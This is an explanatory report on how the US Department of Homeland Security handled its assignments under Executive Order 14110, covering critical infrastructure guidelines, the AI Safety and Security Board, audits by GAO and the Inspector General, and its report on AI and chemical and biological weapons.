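# What Executive Order 14110 Asked of the Department of Homeland Security, and What the Department Did

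## What did the order ask of DHS, and who in the department did the work?

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), was the Biden administration's main directive on artificial intelligence (AI). President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The order assigned tasks with deadlines to most of the large federal departments, on subjects from biological weapons to tenant screening.

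A good part of the order's security work went to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress created in 2002 and whose agencies cover border control, immigration, disaster response and infrastructure security. Because DHS covers so many areas, its tasks ranged from writing safety advice for power and water companies to writing a visa guide for machine-learning researchers.

Ballotpedia's *Securing Our Borders* explains that an executive order is a directive from the president that requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action. It cannot provide new money or legal powers, which only Congress can grant. The closing section of Biden's order required officials to act within existing law and available funding. It also created no right to enforce the order in court, so a missed deadline carried no legal penalty. Pressure to meet deadlines came from the White House,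 where Biden set up an AI Council that included the Secretary of Homeland Security to see that agencies did their work on time.

### The tasks and their deadlines

Eleven provisions put DHS in the lead, in some cases alongside another department. The deadlines run from 30 October 2023 unless the table gives another starting point.

| Subsection | Task | Deadline | Calendar date | Responsible under the order |
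|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3(a)(iii) | Work the government's AI Risk Management Framework into safety and security guidelines for owners and operators of critical infrastructure | 180 days | 27 April 2024 | Secretary, with Commerce, the lead agency for each infrastructure sector and other regulators |
| 4.3(a)(v) | Set up an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on critical infrastructure | None | None | Secretary |
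| 4.3(b) | Run a pilot using AI to find and fix flaws in government software; report the results to the national security adviser | 180 days for the pilot, 270 for the report | 27 April and 26 July 2024 | Secretary, for systems outside national security |
| 4.4(a)(i) | Evaluate how AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; report to the President | 180 days | 27 April 2024 | Secretary, consulting Energy and the White House science office |
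| 4.4(b)(iv) | Develop a framework for stress-testing the screening of synthetic DNA orders; then report every year | 180 days after the science office's own screening framework | About 26 October 2024 | Secretary, consulting other agencies |
| 5.1(a) | Speed up visa processing and keep appointments available for AI experts | 90 days | 28 January 2024 | Secretary, jointly with the Secretary of State |
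| 5.1(d) | Review immigration routes for AI experts and start any policy changes needed; continue the H-1B work visa rulemaking | 180 days | 27 April 2024 | Secretary |
| 5.1(f) | Use discretionary powers to attract foreigners with AI skills | None | None | Secretary, jointly with the Secretary of State |
| 5.1(g) | Publish a guide for AI experts and a report on their use of the immigration system | 120 days | 27 February 2024 | Secretary, consulting State, Commerce and the science office |
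| 5.2(d) | Develop a programme against theft of AI-related intellectual property | 180 days | 27 April 2024 | Secretary, through the National Intellectual Property Rights Coordination Center |
| 11(d) | Plan how to promote the infrastructure guidelines abroad; then report to the President on cross-border risks | 270 days for the plan; 180 more for the report | 26 July 2024; 22 January 2025 at the latest | Secretary, with the Secretary of State |

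Five of these deadlines fell on Saturday, 27 April 2024. DHS released the infrastructure guidelines on Monday, 29 April.

Some of the tasks were much easier to fail than others. A requirement to publish a guide online is not met until the guide appears. But 5.1(a) required the two Secretaries only to take "appropriate steps", and 5.1(d) required the Secretary of Homeland Security only to start whatever policy changes the Secretary judged necessary and to "consider" a further rulemaking on permanent residence. The department could have met that last requirement by considering a rulemaking and deciding against it.

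The order did not always require DHS to publish its work. Biden explicitly required publication in section 5.1(g), but the CBRN evaluation was for the President and the results of the software pilot were for the national security adviser. DHS could deliver these documents on time and publish them months later or not at all.

DHS also supported work that other departments led, including the Commerce Department's guidelines for AI developers and the Attorney General's report on AI in criminal justice. Those tasks are not in the table because DHS was responsible only for its advice.

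### Offices, and a task force that the order never mentions

Biden named a responsible DHS office for just one of the eleven tasks. That office was the National Intellectual Property Rights Coordination Center, which brings together agencies that fight counterfeiting and piracy. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, appears twice in the order, both times in connection with other agencies' assignments. CISA's director was to coordinate the sector risk assessments that those agencies had to give the Secretary, and CISA was to help shape advice to the government on red-teaming, which means attacking an AI system to find its faults.

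The order assigned everything else to the Secretary, who was then Alejandro Mayorkas, and he could delegate it to any part of the department. Judging by each office's standing responsibilities, the infrastructure and software tasks probably belonged with CISA, the CBRN evaluation with the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, and the visa measures with US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides petitions. The plan to promote the guidelines abroad is harder to place, since it could have gone to CISA or the department's policy staff.

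The DHS AI Task Force did not run the whole programme. Mayorkas had created it in a memo of 20 April 2023, six months before the order, and appointed Dimitri Kusnezov (the under secretary for science and technology) and Eric Hysen (the chief information officer) as co-chairs. According to ExecutiveGov (2023), three of its four priorities were to apply AI to screening cargo and detecting goods made with forced labour, to intercepting fentanyl, and to digital forensic tools for finding victims of online child sexual abuse. The fourth, working with industry and academics on what AI meant for the security of critical infrastructure, is the only one that clearly overlaps with what Biden later asked for.

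The memo gave the Task Force a year, which could be extended. According to FEDagent's *DHS Launches Artificial Intelligence Task Force, New Efforts on China Security*, the co-chairs had to give Mayorkas a concept of operations within 45 days and progress reports every 60 days after that, but ExecutiveGov reported that the concept and a progress report were both due at 60 days.

Some in Congress thought the priorities were wrong. In a letter of 15 May 2023 from the House Oversight Committee (2023), Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired its technology subcommittee, complained that Mayorkas had written four tasks without using the words "border security". She also worried that another AI body would further fragment the federal approach.

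The order does not mention the DHS Task Force. Biden did create an AI task force at the Department of Health and Human Services to write a strategic plan, and another at the White House to speed up the hiring of technologists, so it is unlikely that task forces in general were overlooked. The Future of Life Institute's *DHS AI Task Force (AITF)* describes a body meant to advance particular uses of AI across the department's missions, led jointly by the science directorate and the chief AI officer. That fits a division of labour in which the Task Force handled AI inside DHS and the agencies did most of what the order required, although the Task Force's infrastructure priority makes the division less clear.

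### The chief AI officer, the roadmap and the AI Corps

In September 2023, Mayorkas gave Hysen, who was already chief information officer, a third post as the department's first chief AI officer (DHS, 2023). DHS made this appointment before the order required the White House budget office to tell every agency to appoint such an official. The budget office issued that instruction in March 2024, when Hysen had been in the job for half a year, and gave agencies 60 days to comply.

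DHS published an AI roadmap the same month, setting out its plans for the year. The roadmap's most concrete element was three trials of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Citizenship and Immigration Services used it to train officers in interviewing, Homeland Security Investigations used it to search and summarise investigative reports, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to help local governments draft plans for reducing disaster risk. At the order's first anniversary, according to FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order*, the department announced that all three trials had succeeded. DHS assessed the trials itself, and none of them was a task under the order.

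The AI Corps was more closely connected to the order. Biden had told agencies to use every special hiring power they had to recruit AI staff quickly, and in February 2024 Mayorkas went to Mountain View, California, to recruit in person. Axios' *Homeland Security seeks AI talent from Silicon Valley* (2024) described a plan to hire at least 50 experts that year into a corps modelled on the US Digital Service, a team of technologists who work on government systems. DHS (2024) announced the first ten in June, together with a director, Michael Boyce, who came from the budget office. By the end of October the Corps had just over 30 members, about three-fifths of its target for the year.

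The Corps seems to have been popular with applicants. FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group*, from March 2026, reports more than 14,000 applications and, at the Corps's height, 50 positions, though these may not all have been filled at once. The Corps helped to build a department-wide generative AI tool. But FedScoop also cites reports that the Corps has since disbanded and that DHS has reassigned the remaining members; the department did not answer questions about this. Chris Kraft, who had led the Corps, was by then recruiting a ten-person team on the same model at the Secret Service, a DHS agency. He argued that a team inside a single agency stays closer to the work than one sent from headquarters.

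### Three smaller tasks

The order gave the Department of Defense and DHS 180 days each to plan, run and finish a pilot of AI tools, such as large language models, that could help find and repair vulnerabilities in government systems. The Department of Defense covered national security systems, and DHS covered other critical government software and networks. Each had to report to the national security adviser by day 270 on the flaws it had found and fixed and what it had learned about using AI for cyber defence.

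On 26 July, the day of the deadline, the White House reported in a fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), that both departments had filed their findings. It gave no count of flaws and did not say whether the AI tools did better than ordinary scanning software. The fact sheet is therefore decent evidence that DHS ran the pilot and reported on it, but not that the tools worked.

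Less is clear about the programme against theft of AI-related intellectual property, though Biden's instructions for it were unusually detailed. The Coordination Center was to assign staff to collect and analyse reports of theft and to investigate cases that touched national security. It was to share information with the FBI, customs officers and state and local agencies, write guidance for companies, and help AI developers and police judge whether an AI system broke intellectual property law. It also had to help update the government's strategic plan for intellectual property enforcement.

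The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), published on 29 April, states that agencies had finished their 180-day tasks on schedule, which implies that this one was finished too. The White House's July and October fact sheets both have an entry on patents and AI, but their text does not mention the programme or give figures for its staff, cases or companies helped. The Center may have done everything asked of it, but a general assurance is weak evidence that it completed a programme with this many parts.

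Biden gave DHS 270 days to plan, with the State Department, how to encourage other countries to adopt the guidelines. DHS then had another 180 days to report to the President on what it would do first about cross-border risks to American infrastructure. The July fact sheet lists the Commerce Department's parallel plan on technical standards but not the DHS plan. In October, the White House listed both plans as complete and promised reports on them in 90 days.

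The report was due on 28 January 2025 if the ninety days ran from that announcement, or on 22 January if they ran from the plan's original deadline. Trump revoked the order on 20 January, so unless DHS had already sent the report, the duty to send it lapsed before either date.

### The White House's claim of completion

The White House announced after 90, 180 and 270 days that agencies were on schedule. On the order's first anniversary, 30 October 2024, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) stated that federal agencies had completed on schedule every action due in the order's first year, "more than one hundred in all".

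That total covers the whole government. The items for DHS included the infrastructure guidelines, the advisory Board and its three meetings, the software pilot, the plan for work abroad and an initial framework for testing DNA screening. The White House also listed clearer rules for the O-1 and H-1B visas and, under hiring, the AI Corps. Biden had never ordered DHS to create the Corps, so the published list differed from the hundred-odd required actions.

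The claim in the July fact sheet rests on what agencies "reported" about completing their own actions, which no outside body certified. The count also gives a finished rulemaking the same weight as a decision to consider one. It covers only work due within the year, so it leaves out the report on cross-border risks and the annual reports on DNA screening. It is believable that DHS produced most of the documents and bodies it was told to produce, at about the right time, and the documents for the larger items exist, but the count is very weak evidence of quality.

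### The Inspector General's audit

The department's Inspector General, its internal but independent auditor, was more critical in a report of 30 January 2025 with 20 recommendations, as listed in the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA)'s *DHS OIG Publishes Report on DHS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The auditors examined how DHS governed its own use of AI, so their findings bear directly on the Task Force but do not contradict the White House on the eleven tasks.

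The auditors credited DHS with appointing a chief AI officer, issuing policies and setting up working groups. Their main criticism, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025), was that the department had adopted an AI strategy in 2020 but never written a plan for carrying it out. Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* reported that the Task Force had also failed to finish updating that strategy. By then the strategy was more than four years old and predated ChatGPT.

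The auditors also found problems in the two offices that are supposed to protect the public from misuse. Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reports that the Privacy Office had no formal process for identifying which compliance reviews it had to do, or for completing them. A check in 2024 found several incomplete reviews, some of them on generative AI tools. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties had drafted a framework for assessing the risks of AI but had not finalised it. The auditors attributed much of this to a shortage of resources.

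DHS also had trouble listing the AI it used. Federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses, and the department at first left out 66, including a facial recognition system at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The department documented thirteen uses at least a year late. This failing matters regardless of the politics of the order, because both an act of Congress and presidential instructions require the inventory.

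The auditors recommended that the Task Force re-evaluate and update the strategy, that a policy working group write a risk management framework for the whole department, and that the two oversight offices fix their review procedures. DHS agreed with the findings.

It is unclear what the department has done since. In March 2025 it cut the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, about seven weeks after the auditors had asked the office to finish its framework and secure enough staff to use it. Bustillo (2025), reporting for NPR, quoted a letter in which Senators Gary Peters and Dick Durbin had warned that such cuts would jeopardise the department's ability to meet its legal duties. With fewer staff, the office may still complete a draft, but it would find it harder to provide the continuing oversight the auditors wanted.

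### Revocation

On the first day of his new term, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which rescinded dozens of Biden's directives, including Executive Order 14110. The Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Development* (2025) cites Executive Order 14148 in a footnote. The revocation ended the instructions to DHS but did not in itself withdraw anything the department had already issued under them.

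In Executive Order 14179, of 23 January 2025, Trump told senior White House advisers to review all policies, rules and other actions that agencies had taken under Biden's order, and to identify any that stood in the way of a new policy of American dominance in AI. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, so each DHS product needed its own decision.

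Mayorkas's memo had created the Task Force, so the revocation did not affect it. Its original one-year term ended in April 2024, a week before the big cluster of deadlines, but it evidently continued, because the auditors were still giving it work in January 2025. It is unclear whether DHS later closed it formally or simply stopped convening it.

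## What did DHS do to protect critical infrastructure, and did it work?

Section 4.3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), set out the infrastructure work in three steps. First, the federal agencies that oversee infrastructure had 90 days to assess the risks of companies in their sectors using AI. DHS then had until 180 days from the date of the order to write its guidelines for those companies. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, the White House was to coordinate steps to make all or part of them mandatory.

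DHS did its part more or less on time, but it is unclear whether the White House ever started on the last step. DHS gave private operators only advice, which they were free to ignore, and they did not have to tell DHS whether they had followed it. That makes it very hard to tell whether DHS's work made any power station or waterworks safer.

### From risk assessments to Guidelines

The government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with at least one lead agency, called a sector risk management agency. By the end of January 2024, the nine lead agencies had sent DHS 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for the election infrastructure subsector. MeriTalk counts DHS as the lead agency for 11 of the 16 sectors, so DHS offices probably wrote many of the assessments.

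CISA then combined the results. According to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, the agencies had listed more than 150 beneficial uses of AI. The most common type was predictive AI, which uses past data to estimate likely future events. Companies were mainly using AI to support work they had already partly automated, and the agencies expected more complex uses later.

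In the press release that came with the Guidelines on 29 April, DHS (2024), CISA's director, Jen Easterly, confirmed that CISA had led the work. The Guidelines cover three kinds of risk:

- **Attacks using AI.** Someone uses AI to plan, automate or enlarge an attack, for example by generating malware or messages that trick staff into giving away passwords.
- **Attacks on AI systems.** Someone interferes with an AI system that a piece of infrastructure depends on, perhaps by tampering with its data.
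- **Failures of design and implementation.** Nobody attacks anything, but the AI system malfunctions or people use it badly. The examples in Hogan Lovells' *Security Snippets* include poor maintenance, statistical bias and relying on AI too much or too little.

DHS based its remedies on the four functions of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. As Reed summarises them in *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*, "govern" means setting policies and responsibilities, "map" means listing the uses of AI and their risks, "measure" means testing and monitoring, and "manage" means directing money and controls to needs identified through the first three functions.

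Suppose a town's water utility uses a machine-learning model to decide when its pumps fill the storage tanks. To govern the model, managers would name the person responsible for it and write down when staff may overrule it. If an outside company supplied the model, the utility and the company would also need to agree on who tests it and who repairs it. Duo reports that the Guidelines recommend dividing responsibilities with AI vendors in this way.

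To map the risks, the utility would work through the three kinds above. A criminal could use AI to write a convincing email and get an engineer's password. A more skilled attacker could alter the sensor readings so the model treats a nearly empty tank as full. Or the model could predict demand wrongly during a heatwave hotter than any in its training data.

Measuring would mean comparing the model's forecasts with actual demand each week, and feeding false readings to a copy of the model that is not connected to the pumps. If the copy fails badly, the utility could manage the problem with a simple device, such as a float switch that starts the pumps when the water is low, regardless of the model's output.

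Measurement has to continue because a new housing estate can change the pattern of demand and make the model less accurate, a problem known as drift. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA and eight partner agencies published in December 2025, covers AI in systems that control physical equipment and warns about drift. It also warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI can lose the skill to run equipment by hand. If that happened at the utility, switching the model off would be a much less useful fallback.

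DHS told owners to choose protections that suited their sector and circumstances. That is sensible for advice meant to cover dams, banks and hospitals, but a small utility without a data scientist may not know how much testing is enough.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked all 17 risk assessments and published the results on 18 December in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). GAO chose six activities that it considered basic to any such assessment, and no agency had fully carried out all six.

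| Activity | Assessments that fully covered it | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 in part |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 in part, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and harm |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 | 7 in part, 10 not at all |

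The fourth row is the most serious, because only one of the 17 assessments estimated likelihood. The level of a risk depends on how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. At the water utility, a model that wastes some electricity every summer is a likely but minor problem, while sabotage that drains the town's tanks is unlikely but grave. Without some estimate of likelihood, nobody can say which to spend money on first. DHS had already built the Guidelines on these assessments, so it could describe kinds of danger but had no sound ranking of them to pass on.

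Biden had asked the agencies only to assess potential risks and consider how to reduce them, and they did both. He had not asked for GAO's six activities.

The guidance that DHS sent the agencies in late 2023 is probably the best explanation for the gaps in their assessments. It did not cover likelihood, the level of risk or how to match remedies to risks, and nearly every assessment fell short in those areas. The agencies told the auditors that 90 days was too short, that AI was changing quickly and that there was little data on its use in their sectors. Better guidance would not have created the missing data, but it would at least have prompted the agencies to make rough estimates.

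CISA held two workshops with the agencies in July 2024 and sent out a revised template in August, asking them to match remedies to specific uses of AI and to express risks in percentages or rankings. GAO judged that the template still did not fully address likelihood or the level of risk, and recommended that DHS quickly correct this and share the result with every lead agency. DHS agreed and gave 31 March 2025 as its target date.

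The second annual round of assessments was due at the end of January 2025, days after Trump revoked the order, and it is unclear whether the agencies completed it. As of February 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with completion estimated for 31 March 2027, two years after the original target. DHS blamed the delay on a review of federal infrastructure policy that Trump ordered in March 2025. New guidance would still be useful, because a 2021 law requires the lead agencies to assess risks to their sectors regardless of Biden's order.

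### The step towards compulsory rules

The 240 days ended around 25 December 2024. Biden had told the national security adviser and the director of the White House budget office to use that time to coordinate work by agencies with authority over infrastructure to "develop and take steps" towards mandating the Guidelines. The White House does not directly control independent regulators, so Biden could only encourage them to consider doing the same. The Secretary of Homeland Security only had to be available for consultation.

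It is unclear whether the officials did any of this, and the circumstances suggest they did not get far. DHS was still issuing voluntary advice in mid-November. A week before the deadline, GAO described the Guidelines as something owners and operators "can follow". Trump revoked the order 26 days after the deadline, and federal agencies usually need far longer than that to propose a regulation, take public comments and finalize it.

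In April 2024 Biden also signed National Security Memorandum 22, on the security of critical infrastructure in general. Its text, in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2024), makes requiring and enforcing minimum security standards "a primary responsibility of the Federal Government". Agencies might have written protections against AI risks into those standards, but DHS told GAO that the government had paused the memorandum's implementation for the same policy review that delayed the new template.

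### The Board and the dispute over its members

DHS announced the advisory Board on 26 April 2024, three days before the Guidelines came out. The official notice, DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), gives the Board's legal basis as section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which lets the Secretary create advisory committees. The Board could only advise the Secretary, who chaired it without a vote and could appoint up to 35 members for two-year terms.

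Mayorkas also used Section 871 to exempt the Board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires such committees to meet in public and open their records. He cited "the sensitive nature of the subject matter". This is a good reason, because companies are unlikely to discuss weaknesses in the power grid at an open meeting, but the exemption also made it hard for outsiders to check whose interests the advice served.

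SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) lists all 22 board members. Ten ran technology companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Three more led Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. The other nine were mostly civil rights leaders, researchers and public officials, such as the governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle. No member ran a water or electricity company.

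Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who used to work at Google, compared the arrangement to foxes guarding a hen house, The Stack reported. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at the software company AppOmni, raised a narrower objection in ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*. He noted that most of the AI developers on the Board sold closed models, which customers can use but cannot download and modify. He said such companies could gain by advising against open models "for 'safety reasons'". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a similar charge in an opinion article, which it republished, but the firm invests in technology start-ups and so had its own interest in the matter.

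Mayorkas replied that it was important to have the key developers of such a powerful tool on the Board because of their experience and their influence over how AI develops. He had also deliberately left out social media companies, according to Maginative's *DHS Establishes AI Safety and Security Board with Industry Leaders*. This explains the absence of Meta, which owns Facebook, but Meta was also the leading provider of open models, so Mayorkas excluded the developer best placed to argue the other side.

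He was right that DHS needed people who knew how the systems worked, but that does not answer Thacker, who wanted a wider range of developers, not a Board without any. Still, the Board had no power to restrict open models or anything else, so its members could at most influence the Secretary.

### The Roles Framework

The Board first met in May 2024, and its main publication was the Roles Framework, which DHS issued on 14 November. The earlier Guidelines were written for owners and operators, who often cannot inspect the AI systems they buy. Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) describes the Framework as the work of organisations at every layer of the AI supply chain.

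It assigns responsibilities to five groups, as listed in Federal News Network's *DHS unveils 'practical' AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. The responsibilities fall into five areas:

- securing the environments in which AI runs
- designing models and systems responsibly
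- governing data
- deploying AI safely
- monitoring its performance and effects

At the water utility, the cloud company would protect the servers that run the pump model, and the developer would test the model for dangerous failures before selling it. The utility would monitor the model in use and report problems to the developer. Researchers and consumer groups could study its effects on the public. Government agencies would support good practice and set an example in their own use of AI.

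All of this was voluntary. Mayorkas said that industry had been "intensely engaged" in drafting the Framework and that it was now up to companies to adopt it. Companies that took part may be more willing to follow the advice, but they also had a chance to keep out anything expensive. The Framework also did not fix the weakness GAO had found. CISA officials told the auditors that it addressed the level of impact but not the likelihood of harm. DHS had little time to promote the Framework because Trump had won the presidential election nine days before its release.

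### The end of the Board

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all current memberships of DHS advisory committees. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* quotes his memo, which refers to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The Board still existed but had no members. In a 29 January letter, posted by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), a senator accepted that presidents may choose their own advisers but called it shortsighted to dismiss everyone without replacements ready.

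Secretary Kristi Noem then abolished the Board itself, effective 7 March. The revocation of Biden's order had removed the instruction to have a Board, but section 871 would have let Noem keep it. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) cites a different order, in which Trump had asked for lists of unnecessary advisory committees.

Noem closed seven other bodies in the same notice, including the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had given companies and agencies a legal setting for private talks about infrastructure security. Losing the council may have mattered more to a typical utility than losing the Board, because the council dealt with threats of every kind and had been the usual channel for such talks for nearly two decades.

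### The order of June 2026

Trump gave DHS new duties on AI and infrastructure on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave DHS 30 days to issue directives and guidance through CISA to strengthen the defence of civilian federal systems and expand programmes that supply AI-based defensive tools. The guidance was also to make cybersecurity tools easier to obtain for state and local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These tools could include the most capable AI models where appropriate.

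CISA was also to advise the Treasury on a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. DHS, the Treasury and the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for AI developers, a deadline that Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives for the whole scheme. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The three departments also had to develop a classified process for testing what such models can do in cyberattacks.

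Trump's order focuses much more on attackers, and on getting good tools to defenders, than on AI that fails by itself. A small water utility might get a model that finds holes in its software, which would be more practical help than it got from the Guidelines. But Trump, unlike Biden, did not ask any agency to assess whether the AI model the utility uses for its pumps is reliable. For that, the utility has CISA's December 2025 guidance, which is also voluntary.

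The two presidents also differed on compulsion. Biden wanted officials to work towards mandatory rules for infrastructure operators. Trump stated that nothing in the section on powerful models authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new AI models, which leaves open whether regulators may impose rules on the operators who use them. The directives in his order are binding, but CISA's binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies. CISA can offer tools to a private utility but cannot use such a directive to make the utility install them. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* therefore goes a little too far in presenting the order's directives as a plan to harden the country's infrastructure.

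## What did DHS conclude about AI and weapons of mass destruction?

In April 2024 DHS told President Biden that AI could make chemical and biological attacks easier to plan and carry out. The official in charge of the work said this had not happened yet. The department asked for voluntary safeguards, not new laws.

Subsection 4.4(a)(i) of the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) required DHS to evaluate how people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and how AI could help to counter them. DHS had to consult experts from the Department of Energy, private AI laboratories, universities and outside organisations that test models. Its report to the President had to identify the types of AI model that might pose CBRN risks and recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing"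 how people train, deploy, publish and use those models.

The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office did the work under Assistant Secretary Mary Ellen Callahan. Callahan said in a podcast of 1 July 2024 (Washington AI Network, 2024) that the office had talked to every major developer of large language models, as well as allied governments, trade associations, think tanks and academics. It then took its findings to other agencies several times.

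### Delivery and publication

DHS announced on 29 April 2024 that it had submitted the report. It invited the public to read the report, but the link in the announcement led to a fact sheet. The ABC News story *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors* (Barr, 2024) was based on selected excerpts.

The full 24-page report came out about eight weeks later. MeriTalk dates the release to Friday, 21 June, while Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) dates it to Monday, 24 June. DHS announced the release on the Monday, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats*, so the office may have posted the report a few days earlier. The order did not require publication, but presidential advisers had apparently suggested it, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations,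 building off voluntary White House pledges*.

### What the office found

The office concentrated on chemical and biological weapons. In *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, Callahan told Nover that it did so because AI was more advanced in chemistry and biology, and some models had already absorbed public information about both. The Department of Energy was also writing a separate, classified report on nuclear and radiological threats.

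The office looked at general language models and at more specialised systems. The latter include biological design tools, which help scientists design molecules such as proteins, and large models trained mainly on biological or chemical data. The office wanted federal guidance written specifically for the specialised systems.

DHS worried most that publicly available AI would make it easier for malicious people to find information on chemical and biological weapons. They would still need a laboratory (Nextgov/FCW, *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats*, 2024). But DHS thought that "cloud labs", which customers operate remotely, might make that less of an obstacle, and it asked for more oversight of access to them.

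According to Axios' *DHS*, the office found that some chemical and biological AI models in 2024 had high failure rates, made things up or relied on doubtful data. The office expected further development to make them more accurate. Outside experts told Axios that some of these errors might be hard to remove because they come from the way the models work.

The office also found gaps in the law. It warned that "known limitations" in American biological and chemical security rules, combined with wider use of AI, could lead to dangerous research results, intended or not. The country had no overarching legal framework for overseeing AI research, and several agencies shared the work. Callahan mentioned one gap, the July 2023 expiration of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which Congress had not renewed. These standards had set security rules for sites that hold dangerous chemicals.

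The office also expected AI to help with disease surveillance, diagnosis and the design of vaccines, antibodies and protective equipment. AI might spot signs of an attack in advance, trace an attack to its source or check whether countries were complying with weapons treaties. Callahan's staff were already using it to refine their detection equipment.

### The recommendations

The table lists the main recommendations, as reported by FedScoop, MeriTalk and Nextgov/FCW. The last column is this report's judgement of what each would take to carry out. The office did not sort them this way.

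| Subject | What the office recommended | Would it need a binding rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Include AI in regular exchanges about CBRN threats with federal, state and local agencies; use the Board as one channel | No |
| Testing | Set a standard framework for outsiders to test models before release and for reports of hazards afterwards; define which answers from a language model are unacceptably dangerous | No, it builds on voluntary commitments |
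| Model security | Protect model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, from theft and leaks; control the release of weights and source code more finely | Not at first |
| Specialised tools | Check who the customers are for high-risk tools and services | Only if companies refused |
| Scientific data | Set criteria for protecting sensitive data or keeping it out of public databases; require extra credentials for high-risk databases | Perhaps, for databases outside government control |
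| Reporting weaknesses | Create a "safe harbour" for people who report problems, including their own mistakes | Probably |

None of these was a request for a new law. The safe harbour came closest, because an official cannot simply promise that nobody will sue or prosecute a scientist who reports an accident. Callahan told Nover that this part "may need regulation". She said the department was not otherwise asking for new powers or regulations "in the first instance", but might later if it found gaps.

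The department's answer was cautious, given that the president had invited proposals for regulation, including requirements for safety evaluations. It still followed his instructions, which allowed the department to recommend oversight instead.

### Callahan's case for voluntary standards

In July 2023, leading AI companies had promised the White House to test their models for dangers, including biological ones. Callahan believed that the companies meant well but did not know how to keep the promise. Some had hired chemists and biologists, some relied on their ordinary security teams, and others had asked the government to examine their models. She wanted the government to give companies common benchmarks rather than test private models itself. The benchmarks would come mainly through the AI Safety Institute, a new testing body at the Commerce Department.

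Callahan compared the situation to online advertising in the early 2000s, when she had worked with companies on self-regulation. Each company applied the industry's loose promises in its own way, and the result was "a race to the bottom". She thought clear standards would prevent a repeat. But she also said that the advertising scheme had no real enforcement mechanism, and standards alone would not supply one. When the podcast's host, Tammy Haddad, objected that nobody was really judging whether AI companies kept their commitments, Callahan replied that breaking them could have legal consequences. She also pointed to existing laws on exports, technology transfer and intellectual property. Those laws might well apply to a company that sold a dangerous tool to the wrong buyer, but it is harder to see how they would require a company to test a model properly before releasing it.

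Her better argument was that standards should be in place now instead of in five years, when the risk might be greater. She said AI had "not yet" made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat. Writing the report had left her less worried, because making a weapon was still physically hard and developers were willing to cooperate.

Two former officials had already commented on the April excerpts for ABC News. Javed Ali, the former senior counterterrorism coordinator on the National Security Council, said it was unclear how far states or armed groups would use such tools. He expected AI to help more with research and design than with manufacture. Callahan's account is similar. John Cohen, a former DHS intelligence chief, was more worried. He said terrorists and criminals had already embraced advanced computing, while the authorities were still using methods designed for "the threats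 of yesterday".

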